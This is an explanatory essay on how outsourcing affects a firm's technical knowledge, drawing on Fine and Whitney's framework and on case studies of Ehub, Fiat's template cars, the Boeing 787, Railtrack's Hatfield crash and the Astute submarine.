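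### Depending on a supplier for capacity or for knowledge

Fine and Whitney distinguish two kinds of dependence on suppliers, which can look identical in a company's accounts. A firm depends on a supplier for capacity if it knows how to do the work but lacks the time, money, space or management attention. It depends on the supplier for knowledge if it needs something it doesn't know how to make.

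Their clearest example is half shafts, the parts that connect the transmission to the wheels in a front-wheel-drive car. A large American carmaker made them for itself and for American and Japanese competitors. The American customer supplied basic requirements, such as the torque the shaft had to carry. The Japanese customer also supplied a highly detailed set of tests. If a design failed a test, the Japanese engineers led the supplier towards an answer they already knew, because they made similar shafts themselves. Unlike the American customer, the Japanese one depended on the supplier only for capacity.

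Fine and Whitney rank a buyer's skills by how much in-house knowledge they require. At a minimum, a buyer must be able to find qualified bidders, write a competent specification, evaluate the bids and verify that the delivered item meets the specification. A stronger buyer can improve a bid, help the supplier with technical and operational problems, and improve the item after receiving it. The highest skill is the ability to make the item in-house. Fine and Whitney leave open how many of the higher skills a firm needs to maintain the minimum ones. This gap is important because if people can't keep writing good specifications for long without designing anything, a firm must continue to do some design work itself to keep even the minimum skills.

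Toyota used several of these arrangements at once in the mid-1990s. It designed and made virtually all its own engines. It designed all its transmissions but had suppliers make 70 per cent of them, so it depended on suppliers only for capacity. Suppliers designed, developed and made its electronics, so it depended on them for knowledge too. As electronics became a larger part of a car's value and interacted more with the rest of the car, Toyota seemed to be building its own expertise in them.

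Toyota also varied what it told its suppliers. It gave trusted suppliers of easily separated systems a range of goals and let them do the design, but it sent detailed drawings to suppliers it didn't know well. In several cases, Toyota spent twenty years developing a supplier before it could leave most of the design to them. It never outsourced some items in this way, however good the supplier was, because they interacted too much with the rest of the car.

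Fine and Whitney combine the kind of dependence with how easily the item separates from the rest of the product:

| | The buyer lacks only capacity | The buyer lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The item separates easily | The best opportunity: the buyer understands the item, can plug it in and can probably find several sources | A possible trap: suppliers know as much as the buyer or more, can obtain the same parts, and may replace it |
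| The item interacts strongly with the rest | Tolerable: the buyer knows how to integrate the item, even if competitors can buy it too | The worst situation: the buyer understands neither the item nor how to integrate it, and may spend its time on rework |

Fine and Whitney worried about a possible trap in how Hewlett-Packard made the Kittyhawk, a very small disk drive from the early 1990s. Hewlett-Packard set the requirements and designed the operating software and the read/write control system. Other companies designed most of the remaining parts, and the Japanese watchmaker Citizen assembled the drive. Fine and Whitney asked people inside and outside Hewlett-Packard what would stop Citizen from bringing together the same suppliers and selling drives itself. Insiders most often answered that their company could predict what the market would want in two years and turn it into engineering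 specifications. That is a real skill, but the insiders had an interest in believing it was enough to keep Citizen from competing with them.

Toyota and other Japanese companies also made much of their own production equipment and design software, which American companies usually bought. Fine and Whitney suggest that Toyota considered these harder than car parts to separate from its other work. Engineers who build the machines know what the machines can do, and can design a car to suit them. But Fine and Whitney acknowledge that Toyota may just have been missing a chance to save money. They call their views somewhat speculative, and Toyota's success has many possible causes. Their table is therefore more useful for spotting trouble than as a tested prediction.

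### A drug company without laboratories

These rules suggest that a firm should be very reluctant to outsource its core research in a field where the knowledge is new, tacit and hard to divide. *Knowledge Integration Using Product R&D Outsourcing in Biotechnology* (Kamuriwo and Baden-Fuller, 2016) describes a British company that outsourced its core research throughout its first seven years and avoided the expected harm. The paper compares this company, Ehub, with Avertical, which did most of its early research itself (both names are pseudonyms). Both companies started in 1998 to develop new drugs.

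By 2005, Avertical had more than eighty employees and a large laboratory, while Ehub had nine employees and no laboratory or bench scientists. Ehub spent about £4 million a year in 2004 and 2005, a third of what Avertical spent. Yet each company had its leading drug in Phase I, the first stage of testing in humans, and several other candidates at earlier stages. Ehub had applied for fourteen patents and Avertical for thirteen, although all the inventors on Ehub's patents worked for its partners.

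Ehub's drugs came from the saliva of ticks, which can feed on an animal without being noticed. Its executives, who were scientists themselves, reasoned that a tick must stop its host from scratching. Histamine causes itching, so they expected the saliva to contain molecules that bind to histamine, and the researchers they commissioned found them. Because they started with a good hypothesis, researchers at different stages had less need to keep exchanging information. Ehub then gave each stage of development to a partner that had the skills to do all of it, so that most of the difficult interactions happened within one organisation.

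Ehub tried large contract research companies for its animal studies, but found them expensive and unwilling to adapt their standard methods, so it moved to academic laboratories and smaller firms. Contracts alone were not enough, so its managers designed studies jointly with these partners, made frequent, often unscheduled visits to their laboratories, and helped pay for equipment and conferences. Research groups in countries such as Slovakia and Brazil worked for about a tenth of what the same scientists would have cost in Britain.

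Kamuriwo and Baden-Fuller conclude that continually outsourcing core research is not necessarily unwise, and explicitly disagree with Chesbrough and Teece. Roughly a third of the 68 British drug discovery firms in their sample followed this strategy. But the two companies they compared were chosen as examples of success, so the comparison doesn't show how often firms like Ehub fail. The comparison also ends in 2005, and most drugs that enter Phase I never reach the market.

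Ehub is a good counterexample to the rule that a firm must do its core research in-house, but it was still an informed buyer. Its few, highly experienced employees had learned elsewhere how to propose a hypothesis, design a study and tell when a contractor's standard service was unsuitable. Kamuriwo and Baden-Fuller note that the strategy depends on a good supply of specialist firms and public laboratories, and that it was easier because experienced managers had lost jobs in the pharmaceutical industry. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about hiring absorptive capacity probably mattered less for Ehub, which was new and tiny and had few established routines for newcomers to learn. Ehub never had a research department, so its case can't show what happens when a large company closes one.

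Established manufacturers have outsourced research too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Outsourcing Innovation* reports that the equipment maker Eaton long gave basic research and early design work on its gears to the Illinois Institute of Technology, and claimed a return more than 90 per cent better than from doing it in-house. Chesbrough later became well known for promoting open innovation, in which companies systematically use outside ideas. But *Open Innovation* (Chesbrough, 2020) stressed the need for internal skills and called cutting research and development costs a false economy.

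### Questions to ask about a piece of work

Suppose the washing-machine company is deciding whether to outsource development of a new motor controller. Its managers could ask these questions before looking at prices.

1. Can our own engineers write the specification and the tests? They should try it before anyone talks to a supplier. Fine and Whitney mention a buyer of machine tools who demanded impossible accuracy in the belief that this would produce the best quality, which may have reflected a large budget, limited engineering skill, or both.

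2. What else in the machine would have to change if the controller changed? If the engineers for the drum, springs and door lock give different answers, the company doesn't yet understand the controller well enough to draw a boundary around it. A different boundary may work better, such as outsourcing the controller and motor together.

3. Who could do the work now, and who could do it in five years? Three good bidders today are little comfort if the winner's software will run on nobody else's hardware. The company should also ask whether the supplier could assemble the other parts and sell washing machines itself.

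4. Are we short of capacity or of knowledge? If the company could develop the controller but its engineers are busy, it can outsource this one and keep the next. If it has never known how, it should decide whether it wants to learn, and write into the contract joint design work and access to test results.

5. Who will judge the result, and what will keep them in practice? The answer should include names. An engineer who is two years from retirement and has no successor is not a long-term plan.

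6. When will we ask these questions again? Fine and Whitney describe disk drives as moving back and forth, with each new generation needing close integration until its components became standard enough to buy. The controller might be safe to outsource for this model and a serious mistake for the next, particularly if the next one has a heat pump.

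## Fiat's loss and recovery of component knowledge

In the 1990s the Italian carmaker Fiat outsourced the design of most of its cars' components, as electronics were making those components more interdependent. By 2004 the company was close to bankruptcy. Its engineering managers later concluded that they had been trying to integrate parts they no longer understood. They found a way to regain some of this knowledge while leaving much of the design to suppliers.

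Zirpoli and Becker studied Fiat for fifteen years, so the case is unusually well documented. Between 1997 and 2008 they conducted 79 interviews, totalling about 145 hours, at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its direct suppliers. Many of the interviewees at Fiat and the suppliers dealt with each other daily or weekly, so the researchers could check one side's account of a car project against the other's.

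Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most business case studies, because Becker and Zirpoli warned in 2003, in *Organising new product development*, that Fiat seemed to be in danger of hollowing out its knowledge. They based the warning on interviews from 1998 to 2001, before the worst of the crisis. But the frankest criticism of the old strategy dates from 2006 and 2007 and comes largely from engineering managers, whose division had gained power when that strategy failed. Of the listed interviews at Fiat itself, half of those before 2003 were with people in purchasing or sourcing, but none of those in 2006 and 2007 were.

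### What Fiat outsourced, and why

At the end of the 1980s Fiat designed about 70 per cent of the value of its cars itself. By the mid-1990s suppliers designed about 70 per cent, and 85 per cent for some models, according to *The (vertical) network firm as a political coalition* (Whitford and Zirpoli, 2009). Suppliers had previously made parts and designed a few of them, but now they designed complete systems, such as dashboards, seats and safety systems. *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes this change at Fiat under the pseudonym "Alpha".

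Fiat stepped up this outsourcing from 1996. The 85 per cent figure, now the best-known fact about the case, probably overstates the loss. Zirpoli and Becker note that it also counts skills at suppliers that Fiat owned, such as the electronics maker Magneti Marelli. Fiat kept the design of its engines, sheet metal and chassis. Zirpoli and Becker also list suspensions among the systems that Fiat kept, but Becker and Zirpoli, in their 2011 paper, list them among those it outsourced. For a system such as the dashboard, Fiat had no design facilities left, only engineers who dealt with the supplier.

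Fiat's managers outsourced component development to tie up less money in research and development and to get the latest electronics from specialist firms. They also believed that a car was modular enough for Fiat to specialise in putting the systems together, as computer companies did and as much of the management research of the time advised.

Cars were becoming less modular. Engineers had once designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another, and a carmaker could easily leave the catalytic converter to a supplier. Oxygen sensors changed this by measuring the exhaust gas and sending the result to a computer that adjusts the fuel going into the engine. A change to the converter could now affect the software and the engine, so somebody had to understand all three, which Fiat had assumed would be unnecessary when it outsourced the design.

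Fiat tried to keep some control. In 1996 it set up a Component Development Platform, a group of about 120 people who were to develop components with suppliers before any particular car needed them. A car project could then choose from tested solutions. But the group passed most of the development on to suppliers, and it couldn't promise them orders, because the purchasing department had the final say. One of its engineers told Whitford and Zirpoli that the group sometimes worked for years on solutions that no car used. When Fiat formed an alliance with General Motors in 2000, it disbanded the group and moved the staff into its technical division.

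### Vague specifications and a puzzling crash test

About 3,200 people worked on Fiat's car projects. Becker and Zirpoli found that the engineers among them had only a vague idea of how to design many of the components they were supposed to integrate. Fiat's research centres still employed specialists who knew the whole range of car technologies in depth, so the company had kept its component knowledge, but the engineers who needed it every day didn't have it. Much of what those engineers needed was tacit and concerned one particular car, so a specialist in a central laboratory couldn't easily supply it.

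In their 2003 study, Becker and Zirpoli suggested that Fiat protect itself from losing knowledge through "shadow engineering", a common remedy in which a company's own staff work on the same problem as the supplier. The later MIT Sloan Management Review article suggests that shadow engineering and monitoring may not keep component knowledge up to date. Fiat's research centres had monitored the outsourced systems throughout, and the projects still went wrong.

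Incomplete specifications led to late redesigns and negotiations over the cost, much as the decay spiral predicts. Fiat's engineers also sometimes asked for better components than the car needed, which raised the price. By 2008 even the purchasing managers were scathing. One said that with the suppliers who were meant to share the design work, "we didn't know what to ask for and what to verify".

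Most of the cars performed properly by the time they went on sale, but the loss of component knowledge raised development costs and delayed launches, which made it hard for the cars to break even. Fiat also tested whole-vehicle performance so late that any change was expensive. One project manager said he had felt the company expected him to be a "magician".

After one important car passed a frontal crash test, Fiat's engineers and the supplier of the car's safety system met to draw lessons for future projects, and discovered that nobody understood why the system had worked. The supplier was responsible for how well the system protected people, but protection also depended on the chassis and engine layout, which the supplier did not design. Fiat decided that it could not rely on luck for the next car and took back overall responsibility. The supplier was glad to return to making components,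 because the extra responsibility had not been profitable.

Each project team also made its own arrangements with its suppliers. When a new chief technology officer took several Fiat cars apart in 2006, he found such different solutions to the same problems that he said nobody would have guessed one company had made them.

### Template and derivative cars

One manager told the researchers in 2006 that Fiat should have brought the design work back in-house but had "no money and no time". Becker and Zirpoli report that Fiat nevertheless cut the share of new systems' design that it outsourced from 85 to about 50 per cent, hired people in the areas where it had lost skills, and moved staff between its research centres and its engineering department. It also bought some struggling suppliers because their collapse would have stopped its production lines. Fiat therefore reversed much of its outsourcing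 strategy, though not all of it, which qualifies the researchers' 2017 claim that it recovered without bringing work back in-house.

In 2005, Fiat began to decide what to outsource by asking how much each system affected the things that buyers of that kind of car cared about most, and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car. Suspension and handling scored high on both, so Fiat developed the skill to design them itself. Brakes mattered a great deal to buyers but interacted less with other systems, so Fiat wrote very detailed specifications and left the development to a supplier. It designed safety systems jointly with suppliers, because they interacted with much of the car but Fiat lacked the specialist knowledge. For air conditioning, which scored low on both, it gave suppliers only broad requirements.

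Fiat still had too few engineers to do all this for every new car, so it divided its projects into two types. In a template project, its own engineers designed and integrated the most important systems of a new car. In a derivative project, suppliers did most of the work on a related car, using the solutions from the template. Zirpoli and Becker consider this alternation Fiat's real innovation. Fiat had previously outsourced the dashboard of every car, so its engineers never learned to design one. Now they designed one occasionally, which the researchers argue can be enough.

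A template was a car that Fiat sold, not a prototype or a training exercise. For example, Fiat's engineers worked out how the airbags, belts, seats, engine and bonnet of a small car should fit together, and later small cars reused that arrangement, scaled as needed. Fiat chose which systems to design itself based on the template's customers. It always designed the suspension for a sports-car template, because sports-car drivers notice it, but not for a template for small, fuel-efficient cars.

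The two types of project also required different relationships with suppliers. For a template, Fiat asked suppliers for new ideas and worked on them jointly. It introduced a contract that paid suppliers for teaching its engineers specific things rather than for hours of engineering. For a derivative, a supplier had to follow Fiat's technical rules and take full responsibility for fitting its system into the car. An outside engineering firm could develop the whole vehicle, using the finished template as a physical example of what Fiat wanted. Fiat could now write better specifications and check the supplier's costs because its own engineers had recently solved the same problems.

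### What happened to the cars

The clearest results concern Fiat's medium-sized family cars. The table combines what Zirpoli and Becker report about five of them.

| Car | Place in the scheme | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat Stilo (2001) | Template for the Bravo and the Delta | 26 months to develop |
| Fiat Bravo | Derivative of the Stilo | 18 months |
| Lancia Delta | Derivative of the Stilo | Similar to the Bravo |
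| Alfa Romeo Giulietta | New template, about ten years after the Stilo | Higher development cost |
| Dodge Dart | Derivative of the Giulietta | Similar to the Bravo |

Some other projects took only 15 months. Over about ten years, Fiat also cut the number of prototypes it built for a new car from 215 to 24 by testing designs on computers. Becker and Zirpoli link this to the templates, because engineers can simulate a system reliably once they have tested it thoroughly in a real car.

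These figures are weak evidence that relearning caused the improvement. Fiat developed the Stilo when outsourcing was near its height and began selling it four years before adopting the scheme, so it can't have been a template in the full sense, a car on which Fiat's engineers deliberately relearned component design. The Bravo may have been quick to develop mainly because it reused much of an existing car, which would save time at any company. The Giulietta is a better example of a template, but the researchers give no development time for it, and the spending figures come from a presentation Fiat made to investors.

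Other carmakers were getting faster too. WardsAuto's undated report *shrinking product development time* quotes a General Motors executive as saying that a 24-month development time had become pretty much normal there and that the company was still cutting it. Companies may count from different starting points, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, some of Fiat's gain probably came from better tools that everyone was acquiring.

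### How much of the crisis came from outsourcing

Fiat had other troubles. Its share of the Italian market fell from 42.6 per cent in 1997 to 35.4 per cent in 2000, and its range of cars was shrinking while competitors created new kinds. It was deep in debt. Fiat had expected its alliance with General Motors to save up to $2.5 billion a year by 2005, but the savings never came. According to The Independent's *Super-Marchio puts his foot down at Fiat*, Sergio Marchionne, who became chief executive in 2004, later recalled the company as a "laughing stock" that kept losing money and was often on strike, and whose new car had failed.

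Some of the harm also came from the way Fiat outsourced. Whitford and Zirpoli describe a long struggle between engineers, who wanted close relations with the best global suppliers, and a purchasing department that wanted low prices. The purchasing department made suppliers of whole systems buy many of their parts from small Italian firms it had chosen. One of the world's leading suppliers decided that it would be responsible for a system whose costs it could not control, and quietly avoided designing the large modules that Fiat wanted. Fiat had given up its own design skills and relied on suppliers who, in some cases, never fully took over the work.

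The best evidence that the loss of knowledge mattered is that Fiat lost money even on some cars that sold fairly well, so weak demand can't explain those losses. Whitford and Zirpoli attribute them largely to problems in design, including engineering mistakes that made cars expensive to build or led to warranty claims. Outsourcing probably did serious damage to Fiat's projects, but nobody has calculated how much of the total loss it caused, and Fiat might well have had a crisis without it.

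The recovery is even harder to attribute. *The Network Firm as a Political Coalition* (2016), the published version of Whitford and Zirpoli's study, dates the return to profit to 2007. The template scheme was then about two years old, so few derivative cars could have followed from new templates, and the Giulietta had not yet come out. Fiat had also left the alliance with General Motors, released several popular models and changed its leadership. Faris (2007), in *The turn around at Fiat*, describes Marchionne walking the corridors in the summer of 2004 looking for new managers, one of whom got his job after a two-hour conversation. Whitford and Zirpoli argue that such accounts give Marchionne too much credit, and that the crisis had already discredited the old strategy and opened the way for the engineers.

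### What one company can prove

Fiat's case shows that a large manufacturer can keep experts in its laboratories and still lack the knowledge to manage its suppliers. It also shows that a company can rebuild some of that knowledge before it can afford to do everything itself. A single case can't show how often either happens. Fiat was also rehiring during this period, and the researchers did not follow a second carmaker that had outsourced as much and then simply brought the work back, so we can't tell whether alternating projects worked better than ordinary rehiring.

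The scheme has drawbacks. Derivative cars reuse old solutions, so they may fall behind where technology moves quickly. A company that gives its best designs to outside engineering firms makes those designs easier to copy, and it has to find firms that can develop a whole car. Engineers could also forget a good deal or leave between templates, since about ten years separated the Stilo from the Giulietta. Fiat planned six templates for different classes of car, so its engineers could stay in practice by moving from one to the next, but only if the company kept them on such projects.

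In 2011, Becker and Zirpoli thought that many other makers of complex products could use the scheme but had not yet done so. In their 2017 article, they still called for studies in other industries, and neither work names an unrelated company that had adopted the scheme. The closest thing to a second trial was at Chrysler, which Fiat took control of in 2009 and whose Dodge Dart used the Giulietta as its template. But the managers who extended the scheme to Chrysler already believed in it.

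## Buyers that could not judge or take back outside work

Fiat's loss of component knowledge mostly harmed Fiat, but three other buyers had more public trouble. Boeing delivered its 787 airliner more than three years late, a train crashed on track that the British company Railtrack owned but did not maintain, and the UK Ministry of Defence received its first Astute submarine almost five years late. All three had outsourced technical work that they or their predecessors once did themselves. Boeing, the ministry and Railtrack's successor later took some of it back. Besides lost competence, poor coordination and badly designed incentives caused much of the damage, in different proportions each time.

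### The Boeing 787

Boeing had a clear warning before it began. In *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior engineer in Boeing's research unit, told an internal symposium that a company that outsources work also outsources the profit on it, and may not survive if it outsources too much. His main example was the DC-10, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s. Its maker, Douglas Aircraft, had built the earlier DC-8 almost entirely at its own plant in Long Beach, but gave much of the DC-10 to subcontractors. According to Hart-Smith, the subcontractors made all the profits and Douglas absorbed the cost overruns, though he gave no figures. The DC-10 also had to share a limited market with Lockheed's TriStar, so outsourcing was probably not the only reason Douglas did badly.

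He argues that outsourcing adds costs by creating new tasks. The aircraft company has to write a fuller specification than its own factory would need, because correcting an omission later means changing a contract. It also pays for transport, stations inspectors and engineers at the supplier's plant, and reworks sections that don't fit together. Accountants then charge these costs as overhead to the work that remains in-house. This worsens the accounting death spiral, because outsourcing increases the overhead and also leaves fewer projects to share it.

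Hart-Smith thought the profit goes to suppliers because they carry little of the risk. A supplier writes a margin into its contract. If it runs into technical trouble, the aircraft company has to help, since one missing part can stop the whole production line. If the supplier is the only source and can't recover, the aircraft company will probably have to buy it. Airlines won't pay more for an aircraft just because it cost more to build. Hart-Smith compared a 5 per cent profit on a quarter of the work with a 15 per cent profit on 2 per cent of it. On $100 million of work, the first earns $1.25 million and the second $300,000. He thought the smaller profit would never pay for developing the next aircraft.

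He blamed the popularity of outsourcing partly on a financial measure, return on net assets, which divides a company's profit by the value of its factories, equipment and other assets. A company that earns $10 million on assets of $100 million has a return of 10 per cent. If it sells half the assets and its profit falls to $7 million, its return still rises to 14 per cent.

Hart-Smith also asked who would write the specifications once nobody in the company made anything. He wanted Boeing to keep enough manufacturing for future engineers to learn on. But he approved of outsourcing engines and electronics to a few specialists with many customers, and parts to shops with more precise machines. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that the engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well.

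Boeing's leaders nevertheless went much further with the 787, which they launched in 2004. Boeing already bought many of its parts, and a manager there, cited in Destefani's *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy*, put the bought-in share of a typical aircraft at 65 to 70 per cent. But partners now designed and assembled large sections, and put their own money into developing them. Lab Manager's *A Product Co-Development Cautionary Tale* gives Japan's share of the project as 35 per cent, the same as Boeing's own. Japanese companies made the wings, which Boeing had traditionally built itself, and one of them, Toray, developed new carbon fibres for the aircraft. The partners brought money and new technology, so Boeing was after more than cheap labour. Hart-Smith had seen a bad sign in such arrangements. When his former employer, McDonnell Douglas, planned a very large airliner, almost all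 the potential suppliers preferred to be ordinary subcontractors rather than partners who shared the risk.

Boeing showed the first 787 to the public in July 2007, but partners had sent sections with much of the work unfinished, and temporary fasteners held parts of the aircraft together. Boeing had planned to fly it that year and deliver it to an airline in May 2008. It first flew in December 2009, and the first airline received one in September 2011. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework* describes the 787 as the most delayed programme in the company's history up to then.

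It isn't clear that Boeing had lost the skill to judge its partners' work. Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, treat the 787 mainly as a problem of integration, and stress visibility, meaning how well Boeing could see what its partners were doing and what they knew. A Boeing engineer who could recognise a badly assembled fuselage section might still not see it until it reached the final assembly plant. In late 2008 Boeing opened a centre at its Everett factory to follow the partners' production around the clock. It also sent its own engineers to help them, and a company that had lost its expertise would have had few to send. But Boeing had never built an airliner mostly from carbon-fibre composites, so it had never had some of the knowledge it needed to judge what it saw.

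Hart-Smith's prediction about buying suppliers came true in 2008 and 2009, when Boeing took over the South Carolina plants where its partner Vought, and a joint venture between Vought and the Italian company Alenia, had built and joined fuselage sections. Vought's plant alone cost about $1 billion. According to *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013), Jim Albaugh, who then ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, conceded that the 2001 paper was "pretty prescient".

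Boeing later made a much larger purchase, of Spirit AeroSystems, the company formed from the factory in Wichita, Kansas, that Boeing had sold in 2005. Hart-Smith had used this factory as a good example. It once made 737 fuselages in three sections that never quite lined up in Seattle, so Boeing redesigned the joints and had Wichita complete the whole fuselage. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 in flight. Spirit had built the fuselage, but investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's own factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Boeing agreed that July to buy Spirit and completed the purchase in December 2025, for about $4.7 billion in shares, or $8.3 billion including debt. Airbus took over the plants that made parts for Airbus aircraft. Boeing bought Spirit mainly because of manufacturing quality, so the purchase is weak evidence that Boeing could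 no longer design an aircraft or judge a design.

### Railtrack and the Hatfield crash

Railtrack lost more of the knowledge it needed for its daily work. When the government privatised British Rail in the 1990s, Railtrack received the track, signals and stations, while engineering contractors bought the units that maintained them. Gerald Corbett, Railtrack's chief executive from 1997 to 2000, told the transport journalist Christian Wolmar that 20,000 of the 30,000 people who had looked after the infrastructure now worked for private companies, and that what information there was about its condition had gone with them (*Ex Railtrack boss Gerald Corbett explains what happened at ladbroke Grove and Hatfield*). Corbett has an obvious interest in blaming a decision that others made before he arrived, but evidence from the crash largely supports him.

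The contracts made matters worse. Corbett said the contractors received less money each year, while traffic grew by about 30 per cent and wore out the track faster. The Irish Times' *Railtrack fails to outsource its business* reported that about a dozen main contractors passed work on to some 2,000 subcontractors, and linked the crash partly to gaps in communication between them.

On 17 October 2000, a rail shattered under a passenger train travelling at 185 km/h near Hatfield, north of London. The derailment killed four people and injured more than seventy. Heavy wheels rolling over the rail for years had opened many small cracks, which grew until the rail failed. Engineers call this rolling contact fatigue, and British Rail's researchers had studied it in the 1970s.

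The official inquiry's final report, published in 2006, found that the contractor Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes the inquiry's evidence about the Railtrack staff who were supposed to check such work. One manager, responsible for compliance and engineering, could not follow a discussion of track work because it was too technical. Another, in charge of quality standards, admitted to having no knowledge of railway engineering, although the job description required excellent knowledge of it.

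Yet some people at Railtrack understood the danger. Morse's *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation* collects warnings that David Ventry, the head of track, gave in 1999. Ventry blamed poor maintenance for a rise in broken rails, from 755 in 1997/98 to 937 a year later, and thought the company was putting commercial aims far ahead of safety. Inspectors had also found the defects in the Hatfield rail 11 months before the crash, according to Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*. Corbett recalled that the replacement rail was lying beside the track, but that the contractor did not get the line closure it needed to fit it that April, and that trains ran without a speed limit in the meantime. According to *Remembering Hatfield*, an article by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, the replacement had been scheduled for a date that fell months after the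 crash. Here Railtrack failed to act in time on what it knew, and more expertise might not have helped.

Railtrack's loss of knowledge was clearest after the Hatfield crash. It ordered a 20 mph speed limit wherever a crack was longer than 30 mm, but it could not look up how many places this would affect because the contractors held the data. Its best estimate was 300, but three weeks later 1,800 places were affected, partly because the contractors had become extremely cautious. Morse puts the compensation and other costs of the crash at £733 million.

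British Rail had no central database of its track either, so outsourcing had not destroyed a good set of records. But British Rail employed the people who walked the track, while Railtrack only had contracts with their employers. In 1999 Railtrack was planning to replace equipment based on its condition instead of at fixed intervals, which could work only if the company knew what that condition was.

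Kemp puts more of the blame on how the government divided up the railway. Rolling contact fatigue depends on the weight on each wheel, the shapes of wheel and rail, the suspension, and how hard trains brake and accelerate. After privatisation, different companies controlled these factors under separate contracts, and nobody was responsible for considering them together. An excellent engineering department at Railtrack would have inspected the rails better, but it could not have redesigned other companies' trains. Kemp adds that British Rail had not managed this well either, and had never mentioned the problem in its specifications for new trains.

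Railtrack went into administration in 2001, and Network Rail took over the next year. According to Corbett, Railtrack had considered taking maintenance back but found it too complex. Network Rail took back maintenance in a few areas in 2003, which gave it some experience of the costs, and then took back the rest by the end of 2004. More than 15,000 maintenance workers moved to Network Rail with their jobs, so it did not have to recruit and train a new workforce. It kept using contractors for large track renewals.

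Broken rails fell from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22, Bob Hazell reports in the magazine Rail Engineer. In-house maintenance doesn't account for the whole drop. Kemp notes that Network Rail also ground and replaced much more rail, helped by a 200 per cent increase in public subsidy. Employing the maintenance workers also did not guarantee that the company understood its equipment. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that investigators found a missed inspection had contributed to the 2007 accident. They also found that Network Rail did not fully understand the design, maintenance and inspection of certain bars in its points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks.

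### The Astute submarine

For every British nuclear submarine class up to the Vanguard, engineers from the Ministry of Defence and the Royal Navy developed the initial design, bought much of the equipment and approved technical changes. About 50 ministry staff oversaw construction at the shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness. For the next class, Astute, the ministry gave one contractor the design work, the purchase of nearly all the equipment and most of the risk. RAND, an American research institute, studied the results at the ministry's request in *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011), which describes the ministry's new role as "eyes on, hands off" and reports that the staff at Barrow shrank to four.

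The contractor was poorly prepared to take over. GEC Marconi had never designed a submarine, but the ministry considered its bid cheaper and more innovative than the one from VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard. GEC bought VSEL during the competition but kept its own design team in Farnborough, far from the experienced designers in Barrow. The ministry had assumed that its own experts would move to industry along with their responsibilities, but many had retired or changed careers.

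The shipyard had also lost skills, through a lack of orders rather than outsourcing. After the Cold War ended, the government ordered no new submarines for years, and employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. According to RAND, almost twenty years had passed since the yard designed the Vanguard. Many suppliers had left the business too.

Some of the ministry's mistakes look like those of a buyer that could no longer judge technical work. It expected only four of the submarine's 13 main systems to need a new design, but ten did. It assumed that three-dimensional design software would cut costs, but the software needed extensive modification and few British designers had experience with it. Unlike Fiat's engineers, who had specified too little, the ministry put far too many technical requirements in its contract, about 13,000, and some were confusing or contradictory.

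RAND says all this detail was also meant to ensure a fair competition between an experienced submarine builder and bidders who had never built one. The ministry had the knowledge it needed, including its own estimate of what the work should cost, but set it aside and in 1997 signed a £2.4 billion contract for less than that estimate. An election was coming, and officials feared that a new government would cancel the programme.

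The contract also tied payments to measures such as the amount of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed them before the design was complete and later had to rip some out. The ministry had only four people at Barrow, so it saw little of this, and it believed its maximum price protected it. The problems emerged in August 2002, when the programme was more than three years late.

To recover, the ministry arranged for help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy. From 2003 about 100 of Electric Boat's designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, began producing detailed drawings, and taught the yard to fit out sections of the hull before joining them. They also helped write an overall schedule, which the programme had lacked. One of them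 eventually became project director at Barrow.

The ministry added about £430 million to the contract, and BAE Systems, which had absorbed GEC's defence business, accepted about £250 million of the overrun. The ministry also raised its staff at Barrow to more than 30 and took back authority over the design, starting with the fourth submarine. Even so, by 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion above the original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

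RAND argues that the ministry should have expected the gap to cause delays and extra expense, and planned for them. It does not argue that the ministry should have ordered submarines just to keep people in practice. The US Navy later faced a gap of its own, and one option in RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* is to employ more designers than the current work requires.

### Lost skill, coordination and incentives

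Astute is the strongest of the three cases for decayed competence. The ministry and the yard both had the relevant skills in the 1980s but had lost many of them by the late 1990s, and the design began to make progress once Americans supplied the missing skills. It is hard to tell how much the Americans' help mattered, because the ministry also changed the contract and added money and staff at about the same time. The yard's decline also shows that people can lose skills through lack of work, even without outsourcing.

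Poor coordination explains more of Boeing's trouble than lost competence does. If the company had been able to follow its partners' work from the start, it would probably have found the unfinished sections much sooner, and it had engineers who knew how to deal with many of them. But its mistakes about what some partners could do came from poor judgement as well as poor communication.

Railtrack had all three problems. It lacked staff who could check the contractors, it depended on other companies for facts about its own track, and its contractors had a reason to cut costs. Corbett said that Balfour Beatty had reduced the size of its track patrols, so the remaining staff walked along the side of the line, where they could not properly see the far rail. An expert client might have noticed the smaller patrols, but the contractor would still have had a reason to reduce them.

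These explanations overlap, because designing good incentives takes technical skill. Anyone who has built a submarine knows that pipe installed before the design is finished may have to be removed, and would be wary of paying for pipe by the length installed.

How hard it was to take work back depended a good deal on where the skilled people had gone. Railtrack's former maintenance workers were still working on the same stretches of track, so Network Rail could bring them back by becoming their employer. Boeing bought its suppliers' factories because the people and tools it needed were there. Many of the ministry's experts had left the field altogether, so it had to borrow expertise from an ally, which luckily had continued to design nuclear submarines and was willing to help.

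### Why known failures mislead

These cases are famous because they went badly, and a collection of failures can make almost any common practice look dangerous. Suppose 200 companies each outsource a major project, 150 of them have lost the skill to judge it, and a tenth of the projects fail whether or not the buyer is skilled. Then 15 of the 20 failures will involve a buyer that had lost its skill. A researcher who studied only those failures might well conclude that lost skill caused them. She would need to look at the 180 successes to see that three quarters of those buyers had lost it too.

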